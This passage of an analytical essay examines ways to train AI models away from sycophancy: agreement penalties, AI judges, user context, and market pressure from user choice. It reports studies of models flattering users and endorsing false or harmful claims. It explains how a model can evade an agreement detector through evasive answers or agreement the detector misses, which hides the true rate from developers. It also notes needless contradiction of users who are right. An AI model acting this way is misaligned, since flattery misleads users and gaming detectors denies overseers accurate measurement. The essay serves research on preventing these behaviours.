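Even when the method works as intended, it rewards the model's beliefs whether or not they are true. If the model believes that Yangon is the capital of Myanmar, all 64 responses may give that wrong answer. If their predictions also assign it 100% probability, every reward is zero and training doesn't change the model.

### Subtracting points for agreement

A developer can also keep the existing reward and make agreement with false claims less profitable. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops preference training from increasing it:

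corrected reward = *r*(*x*, *y*) − λ × *g*(*x*, *y*)

As before, *r* is the original score, and *g* is 1 if the answer agrees with the user's false claim and 0 otherwise. The penalty λ is

λ = (1/β) × log(*m*₁ / *m*₀), or zero if that is negative

Here β is the optimization strength, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the average weights, exp(β*r*), of agreeing answers and of the rest.

In the earlier example, every correction scores 1, while 90% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 10% score 3. With β at 2, *m*₁ is about 41.2 and *m*₀ is about 7.4, so the penalty is 0.86. With β at 0.5, the formula gives no penalty, because training on those scores would already reduce agreement. A developer who strengthens the optimization therefore has to recalculate the penalty.

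This penalty only keeps agreement at its starting level, so a model that agreed with 85% of its users' false claims after SFT would still agree with 85% of them. A developer who wants a lower rate needs a larger penalty, and would probably use the same one for all prompts because calculating one for each is impractical.

Shapira and colleagues have not trained a model with their correction. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who subtracted a similar agreement signal from the reward and reduced sycophancy when a program selected the best of several answers.

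### Detecting agreement

The formula assumes that a program can detect when an answer agrees with a false claim. The program could be a language-model judge, a small model trained for the task, or a probe, which checks a model's internal activity for signs of agreement.

*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) includes a judge prompt that sorts answers into three groups. An answer counts as sycophancy if it accepts the user's premise, as rejection if it disputes it, and as neither if it is neutral, evasive or off topic. The classification doesn't depend on whether the premise is true, so agreeing with a user who is right would also count as sycophancy. Before using the prompt to penalize sycophancy, a developer would have to work out which users were wrong.

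Evasive answers are another problem. If a model loses points only for agreeing with a false belief, it can avoid the penalty by replying that the question is complicated, which doesn't help a user who is about to act on that belief.

The detector will also miss some agreement. Users often imply their views instead of stating them, and an answer can endorse a view indirectly too. The grader that Bhattacharjee and colleagues built matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of 299 answers. That is accurate enough for comparing models, but training would push a model toward the kinds of answers the grader gets wrong.

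Suppose half of a model's answers agree with a false claim, agreeing answers score 0.5 more than corrections, and the penalty for detected agreement is 2. With β at 2, a perfect detector would reduce agreement to about 5%. If the detector missed one agreeing answer in ten, agreement would fall only to 24%. The developer would see a rate of only 3%, because the detector would miss most of the remaining agreement.

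Stronger optimization makes this worse. With β at 4, the true rate would be 43%, while the detector would report about 0.1%. The developer should therefore measure the results with a different detector and preferably have people check some of the answers that neither detector flagged.

### How independent is the judge?

All four methods stop the user from rewarding an answer directly, but human approval can still affect the result indirectly, and someone other than the user decides what counts as a good answer.

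| Method | What defines a good answer | How human approval can still affect it |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge | Criteria that the developer or another model writes | Through the judge's own training |
| Synthetic disagreement | The labels on the claims | Through the ordinary examples in the mix |
| Truth serum | The model's other answers | Through habits that all the answers share |
| Agreement penalty | The original reward and the detector | Through the original reward, if people's choices shaped it |

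The AI judge raises the most doubts because its scores reflect both the developer's criteria and its own habits. If the judge and the assistant both learned from people who liked reassurance, the judge may treat reassurance as a sign of quality. The rubric study can't show whether this happened, because every run used the same judge.

Forensic experts gave different scores depending on which side they thought they were working for. An AI judge can favour the developer without any such allegiance, because the developer can choose the model, rewrite the rubric and discard any version whose verdicts it dislikes. If the developer picks the judge whose scores best match users' clicks, users' verdicts still influence the reward through that choice.

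AI judges do have the advantage of being easier to inspect than human raters. An outsider who read the social harmony rubric would immediately see the problem, whereas a crowdworker's preference for agreement shows up only after thousands of choices. Developers could publish their rubrics, or at least show them to an auditor.

A rubric doesn't reveal the judge's bias, but a developer can easily test for it. The developer could show the judge the answer "The capital of Australia is Canberra" twice, once in reply to a user who believes this and once to a user who believes the capital is Sydney. Under a rubric for accuracy, both should get the same score. If the second score is lower across many such pairs, the judge favors answers that agree with the user, and training on its scores will teach the assistant to give them.

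## What is lost when someone else judges on the user's behalf?

An outside judge can check that Canberra is the capital of Australia without knowing anything about the user, but personal advice is harder to judge. A judge who reads one message and one reply usually doesn't know what the user wants to achieve, what she has already tried, what she can afford or how bluntly she likes to hear bad news. The judge also won't learn how the advice turned out unless the developer arranges to ask later. New audit firms also start out knowing little about a client, but they have months to learn its business, while a rater may have a few minutes.

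### The same reply to two users

In an invented example, a user writes, "I'm using $20,000 of my savings to pay off my student loan. Good plan?" The assistant replies, "Yes, that's a sensible plan, and it will feel great to be free of the debt."

Ana has $60,000 in savings, a secure job and a loan at 8% interest, so the reply is sound advice for her. Ben has $21,000, a loan at 3% and a contract that ends next month. The same reply is inappropriate agreement for him, because he may soon need that money for rent.

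A judge who sees only the message and the reply has to give a reply the same score whether Ana or Ben sent the message. Suppose 70% of the people who send it are like Ana and the rest are like Ben. Approval is worth 1 point to Ana and −3 to Ben, while asking how much money would be left is worth 0.5 to either of them. Approval then averages −0.2, so a sensible judge would prefer the question. Approval would average more than the question only if more than 87.5% of senders were like Ana. Preferring the question protects Ben, but Ana has to answer a question she didn't need. A judge who knew the facts could have rewarded a direct answer to each of them.

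The assistant needs those facts too. If only the judge can see Ben's bank balance, the assistant can't learn to treat him differently from Ana, and training can only push it towards the reply that does best on average.

### How much outside judges miss

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, scored the same advice with and without facts of this kind. They collected answers to health and money questions from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in those fields invented clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. An AI judge rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, either for a generic user or for one of these clients.

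A judge without the user's profile scored the answers about 5, or "safe". With the profile, the scores were 5 to 6 for clients with low vulnerability, but only 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for those with high vulnerability. The judge without the profile therefore overestimated safety by about two points for highly vulnerable clients.

Users can supply some of the missing facts themselves. The researchers asked regular users of AI models which facts they would mention when seeking advice, and asked professionals which facts mattered most. The two top-five lists were nearly the same for health and shared about four facts for finance. But adding five such facts to the question raised the score for highly vulnerable clients only to almost 4, still about a point below the score from a judge without the profile.

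Kempermann and colleagues didn't check their AI judge against human experts, and the judge may give any answer a lower score when the profile lists enough hardship. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but the gap appeared with all three models and in both subjects.

In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) compared AI judges' verdicts with those of real users. They built a tool that infers a profile of a researcher's interests from papers she picks, suggests ways to tailor a report to her, and writes the report. In 90-minute interviews, 21 computer scientists gave 1,044 judgments of the profiles, suggestions and reports, and were satisfied 73% of the time.

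The researchers then gave four language models the same material the users had seen, along with a few examples, and asked them to predict whether the user was satisfied. The test contained two liked items for every disliked one, so a judge that always guessed "satisfied" would be right two-thirds of the time. None of the models did significantly better than that. Some of the users' reasons, such as doubts about whether the tool could carry out its own suggestion, weren't in the material, and more context wouldn't have helped a judge with those.

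This failure matters less for sycophancy than it may seem, because clicks also measure satisfaction, and a judge that predicted satisfaction perfectly would reward flattery whenever users enjoy it. Losing knowledge of what the user needs is more worrying.

AI judges also have trouble using facts they do have. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tests whether judges notice when a reply makes too little or too much use of what the assistant knows about the user. On 100 of its scenarios, two human annotators each recognized 94.4% of the replies that made too little use of it, while the best AI judge recognized 63.9%. AI judges often complained instead that the reply was too personal.

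Zhang, Liu and August (2026) found in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* that language models marked 20–40% more facts about a user as relevant than people did. People judged personalized replies no better than generic ones in 54.6% of cases, but AI judges widely rated the personalized replies higher. Most of the human raters in these two studies were also outsiders, so the results favour human judges over AI judges but don't show how close either comes to the user's own view.

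### When context invites agreement

Giving the judge and the assistant more facts about the user may not solve the problem, because assistants that have those facts tend to agree with the user more. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages, each written to get a model to agree with a particular invented user. When a one-paragraph profile of that user came just before the message, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

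Adding a different user's profile changed little, so the extra text alone didn't cause the effect. The effect was also weaker when a long, unrelated conversation about science and coding separated the profile from the message, with inappropriate agreement only 2.42 points above its level without any added text. The researchers caution that invented users express their preferences more plainly than real ones, so the effect is probably smaller in ordinary use.

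Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American students send their everyday questions to a chatbot for two weeks. The researchers then asked five models about ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. Each model answered with no context, with a student's chat history, or with a memory profile (a short summary of the student drawn from that history). The table shows how often the models failed to suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

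| Model | No context | Change with chat history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |

The changes are regression estimates based on only ten conflicts. Still, a short summary usually had a larger effect than the whole history it summarized. The summary came with an instruction to personalize the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the facts in the summary. Conversations unrelated to the student also raised agreement in three models, by 5 to 15 points, whereas unrelated technical text slightly lowered it in the tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues. Some of the effect of a long history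 may therefore have little to do with the user.

Both studies tested assistants rather than judges, but an AI judge is the same kind of model and could easily become more lenient too if it reads a sympathetic profile. Training only on anonymous messages also has a drawback. However independent the judge is, the assistant gets no practice at disagreeing with someone it knows a lot about, and it may later be used with a memory profile attached.

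### Contradicting users who are right

An assistant that suggests a vegetarian restaurant to a vegetarian is rightly following her preferences. Batzner and colleagues warn that tests with invented personas can confuse this kind of personalization with sycophancy. A judge who marks down all agreement makes the same mistake and would penalize the assistant for telling Ana that her plan is sensible.

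Suppose 80% of users' claims are right, and a model agrees with 95% of the right claims and 50% of the wrong ones, so it responds wrongly to 14% of all claims. The developer then subtracts 1 point from the reward for every agreeing answer, with an optimization strength β of 2 and a reward that is otherwise neutral. Under the idealized formula of Shapira and colleagues, agreement falls to 12% for wrong claims and 72% for right ones. The model now responds wrongly to 25% of all claims, but a test with only mistaken users would show only the drop in agreement from 50% to 12%. Applying the penalty only to wrong claims would have cut the errors to about 6%.

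To tell the two errors apart, a judge must assess the user's claim as well as the reply. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader gives each claim one of seven validity labels: valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, religious or value-based, and unverifiable. For example, "My boss yelled at me today" is unverifiable. The grader normally treats such claims as real experiences unless they show signs of distorted thinking.

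The grader uses the validity label and a rating of how far the reply agrees to distinguish inappropriate agreement from *inappropriate pushback*, which means strongly challenging a valid claim. Other labels record how much harm each error could do. Agreeing with a false health claim can be dangerous, and so can talking a patient out of a correct medical decision.

Few studies measure needless disagreement. The messages in the 14-model test contain only invalid, contested or unverifiable claims, so a model that challenged everything would score very well. The test by Jain and colleagues has the same weakness, because every conflict in it involves someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. The clearest evidence still comes from Beigi and colleagues, who found that models trained to imitate synthetic disagreement often rejected correct suggestions.

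Judge models differ widely in how readily they flag errors. In *PersEvalBench*, Kimi K2.5 detected 66.5% of personalization errors with a false-alarm rate of 24.6%, while Qwen3-32B detected 32.0% with a false-alarm rate of 2.5%. A developer who chose the judge that detects more errors would also penalize a fair number of good replies.

### Facts without the opinion

For personal advice, a developer who hides the user's opinion from the judge still has to pass on the facts. In Ben's case, the judge would see his savings, loan and contract, but not that he likes the plan. None of the studies above tested this as a training method, so the case for it rests on reasoning.

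Facts are hard to separate from opinions. When Ben says "I want this debt gone because it keeps me awake", he reveals the answer he wants, but he also states an aim that could change the right advice. The facts also usually come from the user. Someone describing a quarrel with his sister will tend to choose details that favour his side, and hiding his conclusion from the judge doesn't restore the details he left out.

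Programs are also bad at extracting facts about users. When Zhang, Liu and August had a model list facts about real users from their conversations, human annotators doubted many of the facts. Just over half of the doubtful ones were overgeneralizations, such as concluding that someone "is learning French" from one translation request. Another doubtful fact attributed five years of marketing experience to a user who had asked for a fictional cover letter. These errors seem fixable. In a small trial with 250 facts, the researchers used a checking model to send doubtful ones back for revision, and the share that people accepted rose from 58% to over 90%.

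Hiding the user's opinion from an AI judge may not be enough. In the study by Jain and colleagues, memory profiles made several models much more agreeable, even though the profiles came from everyday chats rather than from the conflicts in the test. The developer could leave out irrelevant details and describe the user in the third person. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite work in which taking a third-person perspective made models less likely to conform in some settings. The developer could then test the judge by adding an irrelevant detail, such as Ben's love of hiking, and checking whether the score changes.

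### Asking the user first

Users could also say what they want before they see an answer. Ben might write, "Tell me if this would leave me short of cash, and be blunt." A judge could then score replies against his instructions. Because Ben sets the standard in advance, he can't lower it afterwards for a reply that flatters him.

Balepur and colleagues built a research tool that works in a similar order. Users correct their profiles and choose among suggested actions before the tool writes a report. Many participants thought this would save them time. But their choices also reflected what they believed the tool could do, and one participant avoided complex requests until it had handled the basics. The researchers warn that such control could keep users away from new ideas. A user could also ask for encouragement, so stated goals should determine a reply's tone and priorities, but not whether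 it corrects a false claim.

Another option is to ask for the missing facts before judging. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, give the example of "Is coffee good for you?", where the best answer depends on whether the user has high blood pressure. They had language models write follow-up questions and plausible answers for 1,881 vague queries, then compared judgments made with and without these questions and answers.

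When both the assistants and the judges had these details, agreement among human judges rose by 3 to 9 percentage points, though the increase was statistically significant for only one of three pairs of assistants. Agreement among AI judges rose by 3 to 11 points. Judges also based fewer decisions on style. AI judges preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 53% to 39% without the details, but preferred GPT-4o by 68% to 32% with them. More agreement doesn't prove that the judges were right, since they would also agree if they all leaned towards the user.

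Users may not welcome the extra questions. People surveyed by Balepur and colleagues disliked having to explain their needs again for every request. This is less of a problem in training, because a developer needs answers only for the conversations it trains on. The developer can also ask users for facts without asking them to rate the reply. Asking Ben "How much would you have left?" would have been enough.

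## Does flattery return when users choose between models?

A developer can keep users' ratings out of training and still end up with a flattering model, because users' choices also affect which models are released and stay in use. The developer may release whichever version wins an A/B test, keeps the most users after a month or ranks highest on a public leaderboard. Users can cancel their subscription to a model that contradicts them and pay for a competitor's model instead. Personality settings also let them choose a more agreeable assistant without switching products.

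None of this favours flattery unless users prefer it. If they prefer candour, the same choices would make assistants more honest.

### Experiments on sycophantic advice

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides strong evidence that users like flattery. The researchers first tested 11 models on 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the writer's actions 51% of the time. The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States.

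In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four such disputes and read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a model over eight turns. The table shows how much the sycophantic replies changed participants' ratings on seven-point scales.

| | Imagined dispute, varying the tone (804 people) | Imagined dispute, varying the stated source (801 people) | Real conflict, live chat (800 people) |
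|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Wish to return to the adviser | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants often called the sycophantic models "objective" or "fair", so many probably didn't realize they were being flattered. They rated a reply lower when they believed it came from an AI and not a person, but the reply affected their view of the dispute just as much.

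These experiments probably overstate the preference for flattery over ordinary candour, because the alternative always disapproved of the user. They included no neutral reply, though Cheng and colleagues say people often read neutral replies as approval. In the live chats, nobody had established who was in the wrong, so some participants may have disliked the critical model because it was unfair to them. The experiments also recorded only whether participants said they would return, not whether they did.

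In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people briefly discussed a personal problem with three unlabelled versions of GPT-4o, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and then chose which to continue with. They chose the sycophantic version 54.6% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Nearly half chose one of the less agreeable versions, so a candid assistant could still attract many users.

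In a separate three-week trial with 1,364 people, users of the sycophantic version consistently found their conversations more helpful than users of the neutral one. They also became slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Users of the challenging version were not significantly more likely to drop out, though all participants were paid to stay.

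### Do users want more flattery than they already get?

Ordinary assistants already flatter, and there is little evidence that making them flatter more would win users. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people decisions from economics and the social sciences, such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and most talked to a chatbot before deciding. Of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised, 62% supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% for a version deliberately made more sycophantic.

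Participants rated the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, a difference that was only marginally significant. The underlying model mattered more. Participants were 5.6 points more likely to want GPT-5.2 again than the older GPT-4o. At least for these decisions, a developer would have gained more users by improving the model than by making it more sycophantic.

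Conlon and Schwardmann also sent standard opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more support than opposition to the user's leaning, but there was no significant trend since 2024. If competition were steadily making models more sycophantic, we would expect a clearer rise. However, the messages were about the same economic decisions, so the comparison provides little evidence about trends in personal advice.

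In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) also tested a less sycophantic version of GPT-5.4-mini. They gave the model four sets of instructions, then had 200 people discuss policy questions with it and 198 others use it for feedback on emails. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the version told to be objective answered accurately 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary version and 9% for the most sycophantic one.

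Participants found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the ordinary one. They did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher or lower than the ordinary one. Each study had only about 50 people per version, so the researchers could have missed a modest difference. The tasks also gave participants little chance to discover that the most sycophantic version would abandon nearly any correct answer under pressure.

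These results suggest that users' choices would move a very candid assistant back towards today's level of flattery, but not necessarily beyond it. Conlon and Schwardmann similarly suggest that existing models may already be close to the level users like best. Users may prefer flattery more strongly in personal matters, where a correction can feel like a judgment on their character.

Averages also hide disagreement among users. In *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of why LGBTQ+ people use or avoid chatbots for personal advice, some participants complained that chatbots were "pandering" or acted like a "yes man". Others valued the affirmation, often because they lacked comparable support from people. A developer could therefore lose some of these users whether its chatbot flattered everyone or challenged everyone.

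### The protests over GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and retired several older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o. The developer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) reported in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that losing GPT-4o was the biggest complaint when OpenAI's staff answered questions on Reddit. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a post with 10,000 upvotes, whose writer said GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression and had a warmth that felt human. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* reported that some users said they had cancelled their subscriptions, but these individual claims don't show how many people left.

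OpenAI gave in within days. In a post that Willison reproduced on 8 August, chief executive Sam Altman said that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o and that OpenAI would watch usage when deciding how long to offer older models. GPT-4o was back by 13 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025).

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Users protested again, but this second retirement went ahead. During a live interview with Altman, a podcast host said that thousands of messages about the model were arriving in the chat (Fortune, 2026).

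The 0.1% figure probably understates the demand, because after August OpenAI offered GPT-4o only to paying users, who had to select it themselves. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by February 2026, so if half of them used it on a given day, 0.1% would still be 450,000 people. But most users had moved to newer models, which suggests that the loudest protesters were not typical.

The protests don't show that people wanted a model that agreed with their mistakes. OpenAI says users preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth" and needed more time to move creative work to another model. But The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that GPT-4o was also known for pleasing people, so some of its defenders may also have missed how it agreed with them.

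Either way, users' choices affected later models. OpenAI says user feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including changes to the models' personality and new controls for warmth and enthusiasm. A developer could respond to complaints and cancellations in the same way without using thumbs-up ratings in training.

### Can a model be warm without flattering?

Developers who make a model warmer can accidentally make it more sycophantic. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style while keeping their meaning and facts. They then trained five models on the warmer replies with supervised fine-tuning and tested the models on trivia, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

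The warm models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models'. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, and to 12.1 when the user also expressed an emotion. With one exception, the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so a developer that relied on those tests could miss the problem.

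To check whether training itself caused the errors, the researchers also trained three of the models on cold, direct versions of the same replies. The changes in their error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so something about the warm style seems to have caused the errors.

However, the researchers' version of warmth included validating language as well as empathy and informality. The models were partly learning to validate users, so the experiment can't show that kindness alone makes a model less accurate. The researchers suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, but they haven't tested this.

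The first experiment by Cheng and colleagues separated warmth from endorsement more cleanly by giving both the endorsing and the disapproving replies in either a warm or a machine-like tone. Endorsement raised people's ratings of the reply's quality and their desire to return, while tone had no significant effect on either. But reading one reply to an imagined dispute is very different from talking with GPT-4o for months, and warmth may matter more to people who have become attached to a model.

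Warmth settings need testing for the same reason. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found that instructing a model to be warmer could reduce its accuracy, though less consistently than training it to be warmer did. Before offering a "friendly" setting, a developer could give the model the same false claims with the setting on and off, and adjust it if the model corrected fewer claims with the setting on.

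### An invented market with two models

Even a fairly weak preference for flattery could move a lot of users over time. In an invented market, a candid model and a flattering one start with half the users each. Every week, 5% of the candid model's users switch to the flattering one, and 2% of the flattering model's users switch the other way. The shares stop changing when equal numbers move in each direction. If *c* is the candid model's share, that happens when

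0.05*c* = 0.02(1 − *c*)

The candid model's share of users therefore falls to 39% after ten weeks and 32% after six months, and eventually settles at 2/7, or about 29%. Some users keep returning to the candid model, so its share never reaches zero.

The result changes if users learn from bad outcomes. If bad advice makes an extra 1% of the flattering model's users switch each week, the candid model's market share settles at 37.5%. If it makes an extra 3% switch instead, the two models split the market evenly.

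That calculation assumes that users who got bad advice are as likely as anyone else to return to the flattering model. If they never do, even 1% a week would be enough to raise the candid model's market share from 29% to half after about 45 weeks and to two-thirds after two years. New users who hadn't yet had a bad experience would slow this down.

In practice, people may learn slowly, because they often don't find out that advice was bad or don't blame the assistant for it. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, users showed no sign of tiring of the sycophantic version and, if anything, felt increasingly understood by it. The study by Conlon and Schwardmann is more hopeful. After talking to the chatbot, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than other participants did, perhaps because experience had taught them to discount its flattery.

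The example also leaves out how the candid model's developer would respond. The developer could win back its lost users by making its own model flatter them. Both companies would then have half the market, as they did at the start, but users would no longer have a candid model to switch to.

### Leaderboards and competition for approval

Chatbot Arena ranks models by public vote. In the votes that Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied, one answer was more agreeable than the other in about half the comparisons, and in those comparisons voters preferred the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time.

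These figures imply that if two models were otherwise equal, but one always gave the more agreeable answer when they differed, that model would win about 54% of the votes. That is a lead of about 30 points on the usual rating scale, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, and it could change the order of closely matched models. A developer that tests many private versions on such a site, as Meta did before releasing Llama 4, has more chances to find one with this advantage.

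Much of that advantage might be deserved, since users are often right. But Arena voters favoured agreement most strongly on invalid moral claims, so a leaderboard that covered mostly personal advice could reward flattery more. The site could have independent judges identify prompts in which the user is mistaken, then publish separate rankings for those prompts.

The evidence on models that compete directly for approval is weaker. El and Zou's simulated sellers became more deceptive as they learned to win customers, but the researchers trained them on the customers' reactions, so the experiment can't show what happens when customers only choose between finished models. In the bond market, issuers could shop for the highest rating even when every agency was honest, which suggests that choice alone can be enough to bring flattery back.

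### What could limit the demand for flattery

Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone probably won't reduce sycophancy, while Conlon and Schwardmann find little reason to think they will make it worse. Both could be right if users prefer roughly the current level of sycophancy. Reducing it would then require some pressure other than individual users' choices.

Business buyers could provide some demand for candour. A hospital that buys an assistant for its doctors bears the consequences if the model endorses a wrong diagnosis, and it can test several models before choosing one. But the hospital may also judge the assistant by how much its doctors use it, so their approval would still influence the choice. A company that sells companionship has even less reason to want candour. GPT-4o remained available to outside developers after its retirement from ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's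 *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, so such a company could still build on it.

Published sycophancy tests would help users who want candour but can't recognize flattery, such as the study participants who thought a sycophantic model was objective. The tests would have to count needless disagreement too, and someone other than the developer should run them. Even good tests would do little to change the choices of users who want to hear that they are right.

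A common standard could reach those users too, by limiting how often any assistant may endorse a false or harmful claim. It would also protect a candid developer from losing customers to a more flattering rival. In the invented market, if the standard cut the share of the candid model's users who leave each week from 5% to 3%, that model would settle at 40% of the market instead of 29%. Cheng and colleagues propose that regulators require tests of models' behaviour before release, which would be one way to enforce such a limit. But users could get around it by running models on their own computers, and regulators would still have to decide which personal advice counts as harmful.

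Developers could also make candour the default and let users choose a more agreeable style in the settings. GPT-4o's small share of users after August 2025 is consistent with most people keeping the default, although newer models had also improved. Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that offering a choice of styles is enough, because most of their participants chose the sycophantic version. But they asked everyone to choose, whereas many people never change a default. If 10% of users opened the settings and 55% of those chose the sycophantic style, only 5.5% of all users would have it.

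Those few could include the people flattery harms most, such as someone who wants an assistant to confirm a delusion. The style setting should therefore change only the assistant's tone, not whether it corrects false claims.
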